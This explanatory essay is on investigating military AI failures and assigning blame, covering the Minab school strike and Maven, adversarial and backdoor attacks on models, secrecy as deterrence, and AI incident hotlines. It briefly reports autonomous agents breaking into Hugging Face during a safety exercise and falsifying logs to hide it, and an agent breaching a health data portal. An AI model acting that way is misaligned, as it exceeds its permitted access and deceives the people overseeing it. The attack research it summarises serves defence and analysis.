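A standard of proof is a probability threshold, like those for isolating a system or accusing a state. "More likely than not" means above 50%. Courts avoid putting a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", but lawyers often suggest 90% or more. In the earlier example, an unauthorised database change raised the probability of interference to 86%. On that evidence, an administrative board could find that interference had occurred, but a court martial could not convict anyone of sabotage, even if it knew whose account was used to make the change.

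When an error has several possible causes, the likelihood of each may be below 50%. If, based on the evidence, interference is 40% likely, a software fault 35% and human error 25%, an administrative board can't find that any of them caused the error, but a safety board can still recommend a repair for each.

The scope of an inquiry also limits what it can find. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, and the Army's investigation recommended no disciplinary action. An official quoted in WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* said that the investigators were establishing the facts of the attack and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The lack of recommended discipline is therefore weak evidence that nobody did anything wrong.

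### The collision of USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. Two months earlier, seven sailors had died when USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer in the same fleet, collided with a container ship off Japan. Some commentators suspected that hackers had interfered with the ships' navigation. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said there was no sign of an intrusion but that investigators would consider the possibility.

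The Navy sent cyber specialists to Singapore to examine the ship, and they found no evidence of an attack. The Navy published its account on 1 November, 72 days after the collision.

A detailed reconstruction was stronger evidence than the lack of traces, because it explained the ship's behaviour without an intruder. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to control both course and speed, so he ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. While transferring the speed controls to the next console, the crew accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found his wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the second sailor slowed only one of its two propellers, which swung the ship further to the left. It hit the tanker about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

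The steering had never failed, because the other console still controlled it, but a hacked steering system could have felt exactly the same to the helmsman. Some of the sailors on the bridge normally served on a ship with different controls and had little training on these.

The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in 2018. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, put more of the responsibility on the Navy. It found that the probable cause was a lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate bridge procedures, and it criticised the design of the touch-screen controls. The two accounts largely match on what the sailors did, but blaming the sailors alone would have left the next crew with the same controls and training.

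### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war with Iran, 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the inquiry. The officials spoke anonymously and said they could share only some of what they knew. They described a series of smaller failures that together led to the strike.

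The earliest failure was in the target's record. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US databases still classified it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting, so the warning did not correct the target's record. Three sources also told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

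The timetable then left little time to find the mistake. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing proposed target lists, but with Maven much of this work took several minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which conducted the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why they expected this.

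Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This and the officials' account could both be true, since the software may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it didn't perform. People familiar with the contracts said the government had primary responsibility for the data, but that users of such tools often come to an understanding that differs from the contract. Training material and internal messages could show whether anyone at Palantir or Central Command had encouraged users to believe the software performed that check.

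After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. Such a check was therefore technically possible, but that does not prove Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly because doing so would discourage companies from making repairs.

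Nobody from Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm reviewed the school site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for this work, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials were unsure whether it would have caught the error.

An invented example shows how much losing several checks can matter. Suppose 5 of 1,000 proposed targets have dangerously outdated records, and each independent check catches 70% of them. With three checks, a bad record gets past all of them 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so on average about 0.14 of the five would lead to a strike. With only one check, 1.5 would, about 11 times as many. The real checks were probably not independent, because several reviewers may have relied on the same wrong database entry. In that case, adding reviewers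 would help less than giving one of them a recent photograph.

### What the evidence on Minab supports

The public evidence makes interference with the missiles or their navigation unlikely. Experts on a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the error was already in the target list, and neither a fault nor false satellite signals sent the missiles off course.

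The history of the target's record also makes sabotage less likely. The classification appears to have been correct when analysts made it, and it became wrong when the site changed. An intruder could have blocked a correction, but no public evidence suggests this, and the unconnected systems explain why the record stayed wrong. The most likely cause is therefore outdated data that people and organisations failed to correct.

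The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump at first suggested, in March, that Iran might be responsible because "other nations have Tomahawks". But some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the missiles were American, according to the officials cited by the Los Angeles Times. By 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) had reported a preliminary military finding that the United States had carried out the strike.

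Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Choosing an outsider reduced one conflict of interest, but Central Command itself made the appointment. In late June, Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

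*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported growing pressure for publication that month. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited CNN as reporting that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, but officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months. The report was still unpublished by early December.

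The UN mission published its own conclusions on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target went beyond negligence because the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The mission is not a court, but national prosecutors and international tribunals can use its findings.

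The evidence for a failure to verify is strong, since satellite images showed a school and the officials acknowledge that the record was out of date. Recklessness is harder to establish because it depends on what particular people knew. The analyst's 2019 note shows that someone in the intelligence system knew about the changes, but not that the officers who approved the strike did. The later warnings reported by CNN would be more important evidence if they reached those officers. Investigators could find out whether they did from message logs and interviews, which is one reason the unpublished report matters.

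### Who gains from each finding

Investigators often work for an organisation that one of the possible findings would embarrass. The table shows who takes the blame under each of the usual findings.

| Finding | Who tends to receive the blame | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign interference | Another state | Operators, commanders and the supplier, unless their security was poor |
| Malfunction | The supplier, or simply "the machine" | Operators and the officers who relied on the system |
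| Human error | An analyst or operator near the end of the process | The supplier, and officials who set the timetable and staffing |
| Undetermined | Nobody | Anyone who might otherwise have received the blame |

All of these shifts appear in the public argument about Minab. Trump suggested that Iran had fired the missile. A commentator quoted by Fox News pointed to the school's links with the Revolutionary Guard and accused Iran of using human shields, though the UN mission found no evidence of military use. Officials said staff had relied too heavily on Maven, while Palantir pointed to the data, which was the government's responsibility. Investigators who find human error could blame only the analyst who put a warning in the wrong system, and overlook the people who ran two unconnected systems or cut the teams that might have checked the site.

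The officials' account places some of the blame on senior officials' decisions, including Hegseth's staff cuts and the administration's timetable, which makes it more informative than a report blaming only junior staff. But anonymous officials may also have reasons to stress their superiors' decisions, so the claims about Maven and staffing deserve less confidence than the satellite images.

The Port Shuaiba investigation shows how a technical explanation can draw attention away from commanders' choices. Army investigators blamed radar that failed to detect the drone and concluded that "every effort" had gone into preventing casualties, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. But in sworn statements in the same report, one soldier said the Army had called a counter-drone system "not a priority" for the site, and another said it had refused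 overhead cover for the tin-roofed command post, according to WSOC-TV's *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*.

The radar may have missed the drone, but that wouldn't explain why the command post had so little protection from a drone that got through. US Army Central, the headquarters that ordered the review, was also responsible for Army forces in the region, so it had an interest in how far the review went.

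Bayes' rule can account for such interests. Suppose a ministry would announce interference 80% of the time when it had occurred, but also 20% of the time when it had not, because the finding is convenient. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If interference has a base rate of 2%, the announcement alone raises its probability to only about 8%. If the ministry would admit error in 60% of the cases in which it was at fault, but in only 2% of other cases, the admission has a ratio of 30. For the same reason, the US military's preliminary finding that it had hit the school is much more credible than the president's suggestion about Iran.

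A military may sometimes prefer to blame a technical fault, because admitting interference means admitting that an adversary got into its systems. In the false report about the Chinese ship, for instance, an analyst's misuse of a chatbot was embarrassing, but a planted document might have been worse because it would have exposed a weakness in secret databases. Investigators therefore need to consider, case by case, who would benefit from each finding instead of assuming that officials always want to blame a foreign state.

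### When the cause remains undetermined

Sometimes the only honest finding is that the cause is undetermined. In April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret on the American battleship USS Iowa killed 47 sailors. The Navy's first investigation concluded that one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, had most probably caused it deliberately. Tests at Sandia National Laboratories then showed that ramming the bags of gunpowder into the gun too far and too fast could have ignited them by accident. In October 1991 the Navy said it could not determine the exact cause. Admiral Frank Kelso, then head of the Navy, said there was no clear and convincing proof against Hartwig and apologised to his family.

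The first finding had blamed a dead man and spared the Navy harder questions about its gunpowder, equipment and training. The second, which took two and a half years and the help of an outside laboratory, was more accurate, though it left the explosion unexplained.

"Undetermined" can also be a way to avoid an unwelcome answer. Months after the military's preliminary finding of American responsibility, Trump said that nobody would ever be able to say what happened in Minab. Investigators who honestly cannot determine the cause should list the explanations that remain, give a rough probability for each and name the missing evidence that could decide between them. If a replay test failed because the supplier had deleted the old model, they should say so.

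Staff should then repair what they can without waiting to learn the cause. If an intruder and a software fault are both plausible, they can replace the passwords and correct the software. They should keep the evidence and set a date to review the case, since new traces can turn up years later, as they did with Stuxnet. They should also warn other units and allies that have the same system, who may have had a similar error that would help explain this one.

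Commanders should also restrict the system until they know more. They might continue to use it for planning fuel deliveries, where a mistake can be corrected, but require independent confirmation of every target it proposes. Uncertainty about the cause should not delay decisions about conduct that is already clear. Investigators can establish whether an officer approved a strike without a required check, regardless of whether an attack or a fault produced the wrong label.

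### Responsibility under each finding

A finding about cause affects legal responsibility but does not settle it. If another state interfered, it may owe compensation, provided someone can prove it was responsible. If the system malfunctioned, the military can pursue the supplier under the contract. Victims may find it harder to pursue the supplier, because American law protects military suppliers from many lawsuits over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. A finding of malfunction may therefore leave nobody who has to compensate the victims.

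The law's treatment of human error depends heavily on state of mind. Commanders can discipline someone for carelessness, but a war crime generally requires intent or, according to some courts, recklessness. In October 2015 American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. About seven months later the Pentagon published a redacted investigation. The investigators blamed human error and equipment failures, and concluded that the strike was not a war crime because those involved had not known they were hitting a hospital. Sixteen service members received administrative punishments and each bereaved family received $6,000, according to Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*. If the UN mission is right that the Minab strike was reckless, a similar outcome there would be too lenient.

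The state has its own responsibility. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state must pay compensation, where the case demands it, for violations by members of its armed forces, even if the fault lay with one analyst.

### Whether interference excuses those who relied on the system

The law of armed conflict places duties on whoever carries out an attack, such as checking the target and limiting harm to civilians. In *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik points out that a countermeasure against military AI can make it unclear who that is, because it may cause a weapon to hit something the weapon's user never meant to hit. He proposes that legal responsibility should pass to whoever used the countermeasure when the resulting harm was foreseeable.

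Soldiers who wear a pattern that makes a model overlook them are using camouflage, which is lawful. But if they design a pattern that makes the model identify a passing bus as a tank, they are redirecting an attack and can foresee that someone may fire on the passengers. They therefore seem to bear some responsibility for the harm, even though the missile belonged to the other side.

The farm lorries are a harder test. Suppose enemy engineers secretly attach panels to the lorries that make the model label them as missile launchers, hoping the other side will waste its missiles. The engineers can easily foresee the drivers' deaths, so on Kwik's test they take on an attacker's responsibility. But an analyst still confirms the label, and a commander still approves the strike. If an available infrared image clearly showed hay under the covers and would have taken five minutes to check, the commander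 also failed to make a simple check that would have saved the drivers.

The opposing view starts from that check. Militaries know that adversaries will try to deceive their systems, and the experts Kunertova consulted expected such attempts. On this view, a foreseeable attack is an ordinary risk of using the system, like bad weather, and a commander has to plan for it. The 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Under the protocol, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

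A practical argument also supports this view. If interference were a complete excuse, a military would have less reason to pay for defences and more reason to find interference after every mistake. It might even benefit from poor records, since they would make an enemy's involvement harder to rule out.

But the duty to guard against attacks must have limits. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, so it would be unreasonable to blame a commander for missing one. What counts as "feasible" also depends on the circumstances. With troops under fire and no second sensor, five minutes of checking may be impossible. A commander who took every reasonable precaution and was still deceived has a good excuse, although the state may still owe the victims help.

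The two views need not conflict, because assigning more responsibility to the adversary need not leave less for the commander. The engineers can be fully responsible for turning the lorries into targets while the commander is fully responsible for ignoring the infrared image. To judge the commander, investigators should ask whether a feasible check would have stopped the strike, regardless of what caused the wrong label. If it would have, interference is at most a partial excuse. The same question applies at Minab, where no countermeasure was involved and a recent satellite photograph would have shown a school.

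Secrecy complicates Kwik's test. Suppose the engineers only disguise their own launchers, and the model then selects the next most suspicious vehicles, which are farm lorries. The engineers could foresee this only if they knew how the system chose its targets. A military that hides those details makes it harder for an adversary to predict whom a countermeasure will harm, which weakens the military's argument that the adversary should answer for the deaths.

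## Secrecy as deterrence, and what it requires in a crisis

Militaries hide how their AI systems work partly to discourage attacks on them. Kunertova recommends that NATO use this approach, called deterrence by ambiguity, to keep adversaries unsure how a system works, what an attack would achieve and what response would follow.

### The case for ambiguity

Kunertova gives the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

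1. To plan an attack, an adversary has to predict how the system will react, for example whether a planted report would make it list farm lorries as an air-defence unit.
2. An adversary who cannot see the model, its data or the checks that staff make cannot predict this well, and may not learn afterwards whether the attack worked.
3. The attack is therefore worth less to the adversary and costs more to prepare.
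4. NATO warns that interference could have serious consequences but does not say which, so the adversary has to allow for a severe response.
5. If the expected losses exceed the expected gains, the adversary does not attack.

In symbols, the attacker's expected gain is:

$$G = pB - drL - C$$

Here p is the probability that the attack works, and B is what the attacker gains if it does. The victim recognises the attack and identifies the attacker with probability d, then responds with probability r, inflicting a loss of L on the attacker. Preparing the attack costs C.

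The third step needs more than uncertainty, because an attacker who thinks the chance of success could be anything from 20% to 80%, with an average of 50%, has the same expected gain as one who knows it is 50%. Secrecy helps if it makes attacks fail more often or take more resources to prepare. It can also help if the attacker dislikes risk, perhaps because a misled targeting system might strike something the attacker values. The fourth step has a similar weakness, because an adversary who does not know what the response would be may guess that there would be none.

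### Secret systems and systems nobody understands

A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because nobody fully understands it. Kunertova says NATO should build a "black box unexplainable by adversaries", but the phrase does not distinguish between these two kinds of opacity.

| Who understands the system | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only its owner | A well-tested vision model whose weights are secret | The attacker has to guess, and the owner can investigate errors |
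| Nobody | A large language model whose answers even its developer cannot fully explain | Both sides have to guess |
| Only the adversary | A model with a backdoor that the adversary planted | The attacker can predict the error, and the owner cannot explain it |

In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) describe the second situation. Operators may know what they set a system to learn but cannot be sure what it learned. Waltzman and Szayna argue that this uncertainty invites adversaries to probe the system for weaknesses.

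A system that even its owner does not understand may be harder to attack precisely, but this gives the owner no advantage over the attacker, who needs only one input that works, while the owner must be able to explain any error. The owner can let investigators see secret weights, but cannot explain to them a system that nobody understands. Secrecy therefore fits Kunertova's proposal only when the owner understands the system, because NATO could not otherwise stay opaque to outsiders and still diagnose its own failures.

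### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have distrusted secret designs since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the device or learned the method. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should have to stay secret.

He reasoned that many people have to know a design, so it eventually leaks, and replacing it takes years, while users can replace a key in minutes. Military AI has the same problem. Many suppliers build parts of Maven, and every NATO member has access to the alliance's version. If a spy at a supplier or in a member state copies a model's weights, the model's owner may not notice and would keep relying on ambiguity that no longer exists.

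Some parts of an AI system can work like a key. The random watermark that a controller adds to its commands is one, because engineers can publish the method and change the sequence every day. The choice of which drone will photograph a site, and when, is another. The weights of a large model make a poor key because training new ones takes a long time and the new model may share the old one's weaknesses.

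There is still a good argument for secrecy. Kerckhoffs said that armies should not depend on hiding their ciphers, but he did not say that they should publish them. Modern ciphers stay secure even when everyone knows the design, but nobody can yet build a vision or language model that reliably does. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models using attacks adapted to each one. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had stopped almost every attack, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. If a defence fails once attackers can study it, hiding it has some value, but its owner should expect to lose that protection at some point.

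### How much an attacker needs to know

An attacker without access to a model can train a substitute and design an attack against the substitute. If the attack also fools the hidden model, researchers say it transfers. Attacks often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar patterns. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues sent pictures to online image classifiers and trained substitutes on the answers. Pictures altered to fool the substitutes also fooled Amazon's classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

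An adversary normally cannot query a system on a classified network. In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues therefore tested attackers who could not query their target, a simple model that sorted small pictures into ten classes. They compared five attackers who knew different amounts about the model.

| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy under attack |
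|---|---|
| No attack takes place | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the design | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| The model itself, with all its weights | 8% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Attackers with full knowledge cut the model's accuracy by 65 percentage points, and attackers with no inside knowledge cut it by 55, so keeping everything secret preserved only ten points. Zhang and colleagues still advise protecting weights and training data, because an attacker needs more resources for each piece of information that is missing.

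These figures probably understate the value of secrecy for a military system. The pictures came from a very uniform public collection, which Zhang and colleagues suspect made the attacker's substitute unusually similar to the target. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the target's accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%. An adversary without any classified radar images might have a substitute much less similar to the target.

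They also tried two defences. One split the training data among three models and kept two in reserve in case a spy stole the first. But each model had less data, and under the attack from an uninformed adversary its accuracy was 10 to 12%, lower than the single model's 18%. The other defence scrambled the pixels in a pattern the attacker could not easily copy, which is close to what Kerckhoffs meant by a key. The scrambling made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but it reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%.

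#### The desert test

Zhang and colleagues then drove a Jeep carrying printed patterns through the desert while a drone filmed it. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the three vision models. When they added the patterns to the images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. At real surveillance distances, a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work.

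The attacker in this test knew everything and still failed, so the result does not support secrecy. Distance and camera resolution protected the Jeep's pursuers, and would have done so even if the models had been public. In another test, an attack that used detailed knowledge of a speech model lowered a speaker-recognition system's accuracy from 82% to 70%. Reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%, and secrecy is little help against that attack because it requires no knowledge of any model.

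The 2022 study also covers only attempts to hide something. It leaves out decoys, such as panels that make farm lorries look like missile launchers, and attacks that alter data inside a network. Newer decision-support systems have weaknesses that the desert test could not show. One is their vulnerability to planted documents, which do not become harder to read with distance. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, poisoning a larger model took no more planted documents than poisoning a small one, so an attacker would not have needed to know the model's size.

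Commercial models make secrecy harder still. An adversary who guesses which company's language model a military system uses can practise attacks on the public version. If the adversary can get even short answers from the system, it may be able to confirm the guess with fingerprinting methods published in 2026. But an attacker who wants to plant a document in a private database still has to know roughly what staff will ask and how a document could get in. Keeping those details secret probably protects the system more than hiding the model's name.

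### Why deterrence depends on diagnosis

A threat of serious consequences does little to deter an attack that the victim cannot recognise. The planners of Stuxnet hoped that Iranian engineers would blame themselves for the damage, which would have given Iran no reason to retaliate.

Putting invented numbers into the formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker and preparation costs 5. The victim responds to only half of the attacks it recognises and attributes, and a response costs the attacker 200. Suppose also that secrecy lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%, a slightly larger proportional reduction than in RAND's experiment.

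| System | Chance of success | Chance that the victim recognises and attributes the attack | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known design, poor diagnosis | 50% | 10% | 35 |
| Secret design, poor diagnosis | 40% | 10% | 25 |
| Known design, good diagnosis | 50% | 50% | −5 |
| Secret design, good diagnosis | 40% | 50% | −15 |

With these numbers, good diagnosis deters the attack, but secrecy alone does not. If secrecy also kept the owner's investigators away from the model and the logs, it could move a system from the third row to the second and make an attack more attractive.

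False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose the victim is so suspicious that even an innocent state has a 30% chance of being blamed for a fault. Restraint then carries an expected loss of 30 (30% × half × 200). Attacking even the best-protected system in the table carries an expected loss of only 15, so the state would do better to attack. Deterrence works only if the adversary believes that attacking will bring punishment and that holding back will avoid it.

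The adversary must also know that NATO can diagnose attacks, or the ability will not affect its decision. This conflicts with complete secrecy. NATO could show the results of an exercise in which investigators found planted data within a day, without revealing which traces they used. This is consistent with Kunertova's advice to demonstrate resilience.

Kunertova wants allies to agree on what would trigger a response and to give commanders authority in advance when time is short, but to keep the exact thresholds from adversaries. These aims are in tension in practice because a commander with authority to respond to an attack within minutes may retaliate for a software fault if investigators need weeks to recognise an attack. Advance authority is safer for steps that NATO can reverse.

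### The disclosure problem

If investigators conclude that another state planted the report that misled the system, NATO would have to show evidence to convince allies or the public. Showing it may reveal how NATO collects intelligence or how the system works.

One example is the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which hackers destroyed the company's data and published its emails. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea, citing shared internet addresses and similarities to earlier malicious software, but said it was withholding some evidence to protect sources and methods. Several private specialists were not convinced. A month later, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, and that what it saw there had helped persuade President Obama that North Korea was responsible. Publishing this evidence, the most convincing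 the government had, would have risked exposing the agency's access.

In a 2015 article on attributing cyberattacks, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued that governments should often publish more detail, because this makes an accusation more credible and lets outsiders check and improve it. This argument is weaker when the evidence comes from inside a military AI system. To show that a planted report changed the output, NATO might have to reveal which database the system searched, how it ranked the report and which check failed. NATO would also confirm that the attack had worked. Kunertova wants to keep this information from adversaries.

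Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied a similar choice in *Conceal or Reveal?*, a 2020 article about secret military capabilities. Revealing a capability can deter a rival but also help the rival counter it. They argue that the choice depends on how the rival is likely to respond and on whether the owner has other ways to do the same job. By that reasoning, NATO could reveal one of several ways to detect planted data, but should hide a method that has no substitute and that an attacker could easily avoid.

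There are ways to reduce the cost of disclosure:

- NATO can rely on evidence from the attacker's side, such as rented servers or payments, which says little about the AI system.
- It can show the full evidence to a few allies, or to specialists whom other governments trust. This persuades fewer people but exposes less.
- It can repair the weakness before publishing.

Waiting to publish a weakness until it has been repaired is especially useful for attacks on models. Zhang and colleagues placed simulated reflectors on vehicles in radar images and lowered a model's detection score from 57 to 32. After they retrained the model on such images, its score under the same attack was 56. They conclude that an attack of this kind works only once if the defender discovers it. Publishing the weakness after the repair reveals much less, though a public accusation may then come too late to affect the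 crisis.

### Faults mistaken for attacks

In a crisis, a state may have only minutes to decide whether it is under attack. The NORAD false alarms passed without disaster partly because satellites and radars showed no missiles. There may be no such quick check for an intrusion into a command network.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals on this problem in September 2026, after taking part in a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese specialists. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports Sisson's warning that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country it acted against might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the action. Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed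 to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure.

Automated defences could make a mistake worse. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes how a defensive system could react automatically to suspicious activity, and how the other country could mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate before officials understand what happened. If the original activity was a technical fault, nobody would have intended any part of the exchange.

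Ambiguity that makes an adversary cautious about attacking can also make it more likely to misread an accident, a risk that Kunertova's recommendation leaves out. The less Russia knows about a NATO system, the harder it is for Russia to recognise a malfunction. If the system wrongly reported an attack and triggered an alert among NATO forces, Russia might mistake the alert for preparation for war.

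Limited disclosure could help. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that recommended system cards, which describe a system's purpose, limits and test results. Outsiders can learn from a card how a system is likely to fail without getting enough detail to copy it. But they may be unable to verify the card, and Shoker and colleagues note that rival states have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. A list of known failures could also help an attacker, so a military could reasonably disclose that a system sometimes raises false alarms but withhold what triggers them.

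### Attacks presented as accidents

A state that attacked deliberately may say that its system malfunctioned or was out of its control. The experts at Kunertova's workshop expected AI to make such denials more plausible. Kunertova advises NATO to anticipate claims of "accident" or "loss of control" and not to let them change its red lines between low-level manipulation and armed attack.

This advice removes much of the reward for lying, because an attacker gains little by calling the damage an accident if NATO's response depends on the damage. But a state that really did lose control faces the same response as an attacker, so it has less reason to admit the problem early. A sensible compromise would be to keep the threshold fixed but let honest conduct affect NATO's response once an incident crosses it. A state that quickly stops its system, helps with repairs and pays for the damage could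 expect a milder response.

Real losses of control over AI agents are now common enough that falsely claiming one is a believable excuse. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

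Some evidence could help to tell a real accident from a disguised attack.

| Evidence | More likely after an accident | More likely after a disguised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the first warning | Before the victim complains | After the victim complains |
| Systems affected | A scattered set, perhaps including the sender's own | Those the sender had reason to want damaged |
| Logs offered | Enough to match the victim's own records | Few, or inconsistent with the victim's records |
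| Later behaviour | The sender stops and repairs the system | Similar "accidents" follow |

None of these signs is conclusive. A careful attacker could damage a few of its own computers or send a prompt warning once the attack had succeeded. An honest state might refuse to share logs because they would expose a secret system, so the disclosure problem affects the accused as well as the victim.

Even a true account of an accident may not convince anyone. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. The United States said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but Iran called the attack deliberate. Shoker and colleagues write that the commander of a nearby American ship, USS Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian but trusted the Vincennes's more advanced Aegis combat system over his own judgement. The evidence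 that could have supported the American account was in a secret combat system and in the minds of its operators.

### What wargames and surveys add

At Kunertova's workshop, experts considered how NATO should respond to an imagined attack on the Baltic region by large numbers of AI-enabled drones. They generally put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, often together, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They saw economic sanctions as useful only over a longer period. They thought escalation would depend on the target, damage and casualties rather than on the use of AI.

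Other research suggests that the means of attack also matters. Kunertova cites a 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who found in surveys that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after other attacks with comparable effects. In wargames that Erik Lin-Greenberg described in 2022, attacks on large drones were less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft.

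These findings give some reason to expect restraint after interference with software, especially if nobody dies. But people in these studies responded to attacks, and in a real case the hardest decision may be whether an attack happened. The expert workshop was also small and closed. A more useful wargame would give teams the same wrong output and the same casualties, vary the evidence about what caused the output, and record how long they wait before retaliating.

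### Hotlines and notification

Governments have started to build channels for such cases. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI safety channel in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called it a channel for "SI incidents", short for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that before the summit, negotiators had discussed warning the other side when an autonomous system did something that could look like an attack.

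On 17 November, two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other. He expected the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

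Jiang has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents. Officials could use it to tell the other side that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because an honest government often will not know the cause in the first hour. An attacker could send the same message, so it proves nothing, but it can give both sides a reason to wait.

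A hotline also works only if someone answers. China suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary. According to Shoker and colleagues, one researcher explains this by saying that Chinese officers try to avoid blame for mistakes, and others think China's military sees transparency as a disadvantage. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the suspended channel, but they rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence departments held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026.

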